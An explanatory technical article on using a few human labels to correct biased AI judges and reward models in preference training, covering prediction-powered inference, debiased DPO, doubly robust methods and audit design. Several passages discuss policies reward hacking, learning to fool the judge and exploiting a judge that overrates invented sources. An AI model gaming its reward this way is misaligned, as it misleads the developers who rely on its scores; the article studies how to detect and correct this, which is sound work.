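In the fourth row, the policy was trained from the beginning with the final reward system, which was the product of all the agent's revisions. It did almost no better on writing than with the original rubric, and slightly worse on roleplay than the untrained model. This suggests that a reward system has to suit the policy's current level, and that a developer can't just write better rules in advance. Removing the comparison of candidates lowered the roleplay score by 3.2 points, and removing the option to reject all of them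 lowered it by 1.8. Both effects on writing were 0.2 points or less.

All of these scores come from language models. The three judges were different from the model that supplied the training rewards, which guards against favoring a policy that has merely learned that model's quirks. But the models may all share some preferences, and judges from different developers often make the same errors. Li and colleagues also counted signs of reward hacking, using categories fixed beforehand and without knowing which method had produced each output. On writing tasks, these signs appeared in 6.5% of outputs with EvoRS and 13.8% with the fixed rubric. This count depends less on taste, but it misses any reward hacking outside the chosen categories.

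The highest-scoring of several candidates also looks better than it is, because luck affects the scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scores better on a small test. The final scores overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Most proposals after the first were harmful. This bias doesn't inflate EvoRS's reported gains, which come from separate benchmarks, but some of the revisions the agent accepted may have been mistakes.

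### Comparison with unbiased estimation

Unbiased risk estimators and AI feedback both try to make up for missing human labels, but they need very different things to be true.

| Approach | Source of new information | Main assumption | Guarantee | When the policy drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimation | Known facts about the data, such as the class prior | Those facts hold for the new outputs | The estimated loss is right on average | The facts go out of date and the estimate becomes biased |
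| Fixed outside judge | The judge's pretraining and written principles | The judge is usually right about new outputs | None on accuracy | It can assess new behavior, but the policy learns its mistakes |
| Policy as its own judge | The policy's pretraining and a few human examples | The policy judges better than it writes | Only for simplified versions | Shared mistakes can grow |
| Judge updated from outcomes | Tests, game results or known answers | The outcome reflects quality | A bound on ranking steps by outcome | It follows the policy on checkable tasks |
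| Agent that revises the rules | A model's study of recent outputs | The agent recognizes failures when it sees them | None on accuracy | The rules change, but unrecognized failures remain |

The estimators' assumptions are clearer than those of an AI judge. A developer can calculate how much the estimate would change if the class prior were 0.5 instead of 0.4, but there is no similar calculation for a judge that might be biased toward confident prose. However, policy training usually breaks the conditions behind the estimators' guarantee, and developers can't detect this from the unlabeled data.

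AI feedback has the more basic advantage that a judge model can compare two unlabeled responses and predict which is better, while an unbiased formula can't extract preferences from unlabeled pairs. Even if the judge is right only 75% of the time, its predictions add information about new behavior that the old labels may lack entirely. This makes AI feedback the more promising way to update a reward model on new behavior, even though the theory behind it is weaker.

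An AI judge's behavior under drift is harder to predict. A good judge can handle outputs unlike anything in the preference data, so an ordinary change in style or subject may do no harm. But policy training reinforces whatever the judge overrates, and the judge and the policy can develop the same errors as they adapt to each other. Updating the judge helps when the update adds evidence from outside the two models, such as a failed test, but it can make these errors worse when the judge learns only from its own verdicts or the policy's.

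You can't tell from the judge's scores which of these is happening. Zhou could tell only because each problem had a known answer that was withheld from both the policy and the judge. For advice, conversation and most writing, the closest substitute for a known answer is human judgment of a sample of the policy's current outputs.

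## How can a few human labels correct many machine labels?

People can label only a small share of a policy's outputs, but a small random sample is enough to measure how far off an AI judge is on average. A developer can then subtract that error from the judge's verdicts on a much larger set of outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, although survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages.

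### Subtracting the judge's bias

Suppose a developer wants to know the current policy's win rate against fixed reference responses. A judge compares 10,000 pairs and favors the policy in 62% of them. People label another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On those 500, the judge's win rate is 5 points higher than people's, and the judge disagrees with people on 20% of the pairs. The corrected estimate is 62 − 5 = 57%. In symbols,

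$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}} f \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}} (f-y),$$

where $f$ is the judge's verdict on a pair (1 if the policy wins, 0 if it loses) and $y$ is the person's. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because its average error appears in both sums and cancels. The judge must not have trained on the 500 labels, though, or its error on them will look too small.

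The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-y)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1975}{500}+\frac{0.2356}{10{,}000}} = 2.05 \text{ points}.$$

The 500 human labels alone would give 2.21 points. Adding the 10,000 machine labels therefore helps only as much as adding about 86 human labels would.

A more accurate judge helps much more. If the judge disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, always in the policy's favor, the bias would still be 5 points but the standard error would fall to 1.09. Getting the same standard error from human labels alone would take about 2,070 labels. But if the judge disagrees with people on more than about 24% of pairs, the corrected estimate is noisier than one based on the human labels alone. The judges that Hossain and colleagues tested on safety comparisons had an average accuracy of 71%, which would put them above that threshold.

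*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) avoids this loss by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a number $\lambda$ in both sums. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and with the best choice it is never noisier than the human labels alone. In the example with 20% disagreement, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.57 and the standard error falls to 1.81 points. When machine labels far outnumber human ones, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This share is 35% for the judge with 20% disagreement and 81% for the one with 5%.

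The same method can estimate a reward model's accuracy on new outputs, but the machine labels must come from a separate judge. If the reward model's own rankings serve as the labels, the two always match, and the unlabeled pairs add nothing to the estimate.

### Correcting a training loss

A training loss is also an average, so a developer can correct it in the same way. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start with the ordinary loss on human comparisons and train a second, more flexible preference model. They subtract the loss that this model predicts on the human-labeled pairs and add the loss it predicts on fresh, unlabeled pairs. If both sets of pairs come from the same policy, the added and subtracted terms cancel on average, leaving a less noisy version of the original loss.

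On a set of dialogues, a GPT model chose the responses of the policy trained with this method over those of direct preference optimization (DPO) 78–81% of the time. It chose them over those of the strongest other method, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, 53–64% of the time. The fresh pairs came from the policy that produced the labeled ones, or from a close copy of it, so the method made better use of old labels but did not have to deal with drift.

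Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, allow the two sets of pairs to come from different policies. Their Debiased DPO trains the policy directly, so the score gap comes from the policy's own probabilities:

$$g = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_0\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_0\mid s)}\right].$$

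The loss $\ell$ on a pair is $-\log\sigma(g)$ if the label favors $a_1$ and $-\log\sigma(-g)$ if it favors $a_0$. With $\hat z$ for the AI label and $z$ for the human one, the debiased loss is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labeled}}\ell(\hat z)}_{\text{ordinary loss on AI labels}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labeled}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z)\big]}_{\text{estimated bias}}.$$

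The bracket measures how much the loss on a pair changes when the AI label replaces the human one, and it is zero when the two agree. The ratio $w$ is an importance weight, which adjusts for human labels collected on another policy's outputs:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_1\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_0\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(a_1\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{hum}}(a_0\mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the policy that wrote the AI-labeled responses and $\pi_{\text{hum}}$ the one that wrote the human-labeled responses.

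This loss, like the uncorrected positive-unlabeled loss, has no lower limit. When a person prefers $a_1$ and the AI prefers $a_0$, the bracket simplifies to $g$. Training can then keep lowering the loss by widening that pair's gap, even after the ranking is right. Xia and colleagues exclude this in their theory by assuming that rewards are bounded. In their experiments, training for only two or three passes over the data may have been enough to prevent it.

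To test the method, the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels in preference datasets to imitate a bad judge, then restored the correct labels on a random fifth of the pairs. In a more realistic test, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the machine labels, and one with 30 billion supplied labels in place of people. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates against the initial model for film reviews and against the datasets' own responses for the other tasks.

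| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random flips, the correction recovered 77–92% of the performance lost to bad labels. With the small model as judge, it recovered 60%, which is probably a better guide to real use because a real judge's errors have a pattern. We can't tell from either figure how much the AI labels contributed, since Xia and colleagues didn't report training on the correct fifth alone. The experiments also don't test the ratio $w$, because the human-labeled pairs were a random subset of the AI-labeled ones, so the correct ratio was always 1.

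Their other method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, comes closer to handling drift. It maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's response to a reference response, without assuming that preferences come from scores. At each step, the current policy writes new responses and the judge compares them with reference responses. The method then estimates the judge's bias from the human-labeled pairs, reweighted toward the current policy, and subtracts it.

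The improvements were smaller. The win rate rose from 79.9% to 87.4% on film reviews and from 66.2% to 71.7% on summaries, compared with 96.4% and 85.3% with correct labels. Adding a separate estimate based only on the human labels raised the summary result to 77.6%, which suggests that the debiased estimate alone did not make full use of those labels.

### What "doubly robust" protects against

Ordinary self-training pools human labels with pseudo-labels. With 500 human labels and 10,000 pseudo-labels, the human labels carry less than 5% of the weight and can't undo a consistent bias in the pseudo-labels. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) adds a correction for this bias and averages it over the 500 labeled examples alone, so it keeps its full weight. When the labeled and unlabeled examples come from different distributions, the method also weights the correction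 to account for the difference.

"Doubly robust" means that the expected loss is right if at least one of two things is right: the weights, or the pseudo-labels. (The paper's statement of the condition on the weights has the ratio upside down.) For the win-rate estimate, with $w$ for the correct weights and $\hat w$ for the ones the developer uses, the remaining bias is

$$E_{\text{old}}\big[(w-\hat w)(f-y)\big].$$

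Suppose 10% of the human-labeled pairs involve long summaries, but 90% of the current policy's pairs do. The judge overstates the win rate by 10 points on long summaries and is unbiased on short ones, so its bias on current outputs is 9 points. Without weights, the bias estimated from the old labels would be 1 point. With the correct weight of 9 for long summaries, the estimate is 9 points. If the developer underestimates that weight as 4.5, half the bias remains after correction. If the judge were unbiased on both kinds of summary, incorrect weights would not introduce bias.

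*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to policy training. Given enough data, its estimate of a policy's win rate is right if either the preference model is right or the developer has correctly identified the policy that wrote the labeled responses. If the preference model and the identified policy are both slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so errors of 10% and 20% would leave a bias of about 2%, ignoring constants.

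The researchers tested this on film reviews, where the true win rate was 68.1%. They corrupted the preference model by replacing its output with random numbers, and corrupted the language model probabilities by taking them from the wrong model. The error became small as the data grew if either input was intact, but it hardly improved after 800 comparisons if both were corrupted. In a separate test on dialogue, a policy trained with their method beat one trained with standard reinforcement learning 57% of the time, although both used the same reward model.

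Double robustness doesn't protect against changes in people's own judgments or reduce the noise from a small sample. In reward modeling, Ye and colleagues prove it only when the reward model can represent people's true preferences. If the reward model is misspecified, even a perfect second preference model can't make up for fresh pairs sampled from the wrong policy.

Removing bias can also make a model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that training on their loss directly was unstable, so they phased in the correction. On an image dataset with 20% of the labels, their method beat ordinary self-training by 5.5 percentage points. On a driving dataset, it also did better when labels were scarcest, but with a quarter of the labels available, it scored 27.5 on object detection, compared with 28.4 for ordinary self-training.

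### Why some labels must come from current outputs

Policy drift tends to undermine both the importance weights and the judge. When a response is unlike anything in the old data, the weights are unreliable and nobody has tested the judge on similar responses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can be very noisy when the two policies differ substantially, for the same reason that importance weights fail in general. They limit the largest ratios, which reduces the noise but also weakens the protection against a biased preference model.

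Old labels also can't correct the judge on behavior they don't cover. If the judge overrates responses with invented sources and gives a win rate of 80% where people would give 50%, labels collected before the policy began inventing sources won't reveal this 30-point bias.

A random audit of current outputs solves this problem. All the weights are 1, and the estimate is unbiased even if the policy has been learning to fool the judge for the whole run. With 500 labels, a 30-point bias would be clear. An audit of that size also has a more than 99% chance of including at least one example of a behavior found in 1% of pairs, but only a 39% chance if the behavior is found in 0.1% of pairs.

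Audits go out of date, however. The bias people measure at one checkpoint may be smaller than the judge's actual bias a few hundred updates later, if the policy keeps moving toward whatever the judge overrates. A developer who uses the correction in training therefore has to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

The same labels also can't both train a reward model and give an unbiased measure of its error. A common solution, which Zhu and colleagues suggest for their method, is to split the labels. A developer could train on one half and measure the error on the other, then swap the halves so that every label serves both purposes.

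### Random audits or uncertain cases?

Labeling only the pairs where the judge has low confidence can make the correction wrong. Suppose the judge has low confidence on 20% of pairs, where it overstates the win rate by 1 point, and high confidence on the rest, where it overstates the win rate by 6 points. The average overstatement is 5 points, so a judged win rate of 62% should be corrected to 57%. A developer who labels only low-confidence pairs will subtract 1 point and report 61%. Labeling more of these pairs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the 4-point error.

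The remedy is to give every pair a known chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. The developer could label 250 random pairs from each group, then weight the two results by 20% and 80%. That estimate is unbiased, but it may be no more precise than a plain random audit. If people disagree with the judge on 40% of the unsure pairs and 15% of the confident ones, the standard error is 2.15 points with an even split and 2.05 with a random audit. The best split, 146 unsure pairs and 354 confident ones, only lowers the error to 1.99.

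For training, uncertain cases can be more useful to label, because a label changes the reward model most where the model can't already predict the answer. But choosing cases by uncertainty alone works inconsistently. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) chose which moments to label in large recordings of simulated movement that had no rewards. Their rule multiplies the reward model's uncertainty about a moment by an estimate of how readily that moment leads to states that currently look valuable. To compare rules, they measured the share of states each one had to label before the trained policy reached 95% of the performance possible with every state labeled.

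| Task | Random choice | Uncertainty alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2.25% | 1.96% | 0.20% |
| Large maze | 2.88% | 2.79% | 0.15% |
| Running robot | 7.06% | 2.49% | 0.71% |

In the mazes, choosing which places to label by uncertainty alone barely beat choosing at random, because many uncertain places were far from any good route. The counterpart for a language model would be to label uncertain pairs among the responses that the policy is becoming more likely to give. The experiments don't test that, and they had exact rewards as labels and recordings that never changed, two advantages a developer would lack.

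Any rule that selects outputs for human labeling by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes, which are the ones a policy gains most from exploiting. If a reward model confidently treats an invented source as a good sign, the rule will never send one to a person to check. It therefore seems sensible to split the human labels between a random audit to measure the bias and uncertain cases for training.

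### How few labels are enough?

The number of human labels needed depends mostly on how often the judge disagrees with people. Without a judge, a developer would need about 2,450 human labels to estimate a win rate of 57% with a standard error of 1 point. With 10,000 machine labels and the best $\lambda$, the number falls to about 1,730 for the judge that disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, and to about 570 for the one that disagrees on 5%.

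The number of labels saved in practice varies just as widely. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the plain correction to six scientific problems and counted the labels needed to establish a finding. The correction reduced the number from 799 to 316 for a question about protein structure and from 35 to 21 for one about deforestation. For gene expression, it reduced the number by only 15%, from 900 to 764. In all six cases, treating the predictions as true gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer.

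Gao and colleagues compared translation systems using much smaller samples, with 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 machine-scored ones. The 95% confidence intervals computed from a language model's scores alone contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Correcting the model's scores with the human ones brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

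In simulations with very few labels, the usual significance test for the corrected estimate too often indicated a difference where none existed. A test that randomly reverses the signs of the measured differences was more reliable, although it assumes that those differences are symmetric around their average.

Using the same inputs for both systems also reduces the number of human labels needed. Scoring the two systems on different inputs raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% on one translation dataset and 167% on another. A developer comparing two checkpoints should therefore have people judge both checkpoints' responses to the same prompts.
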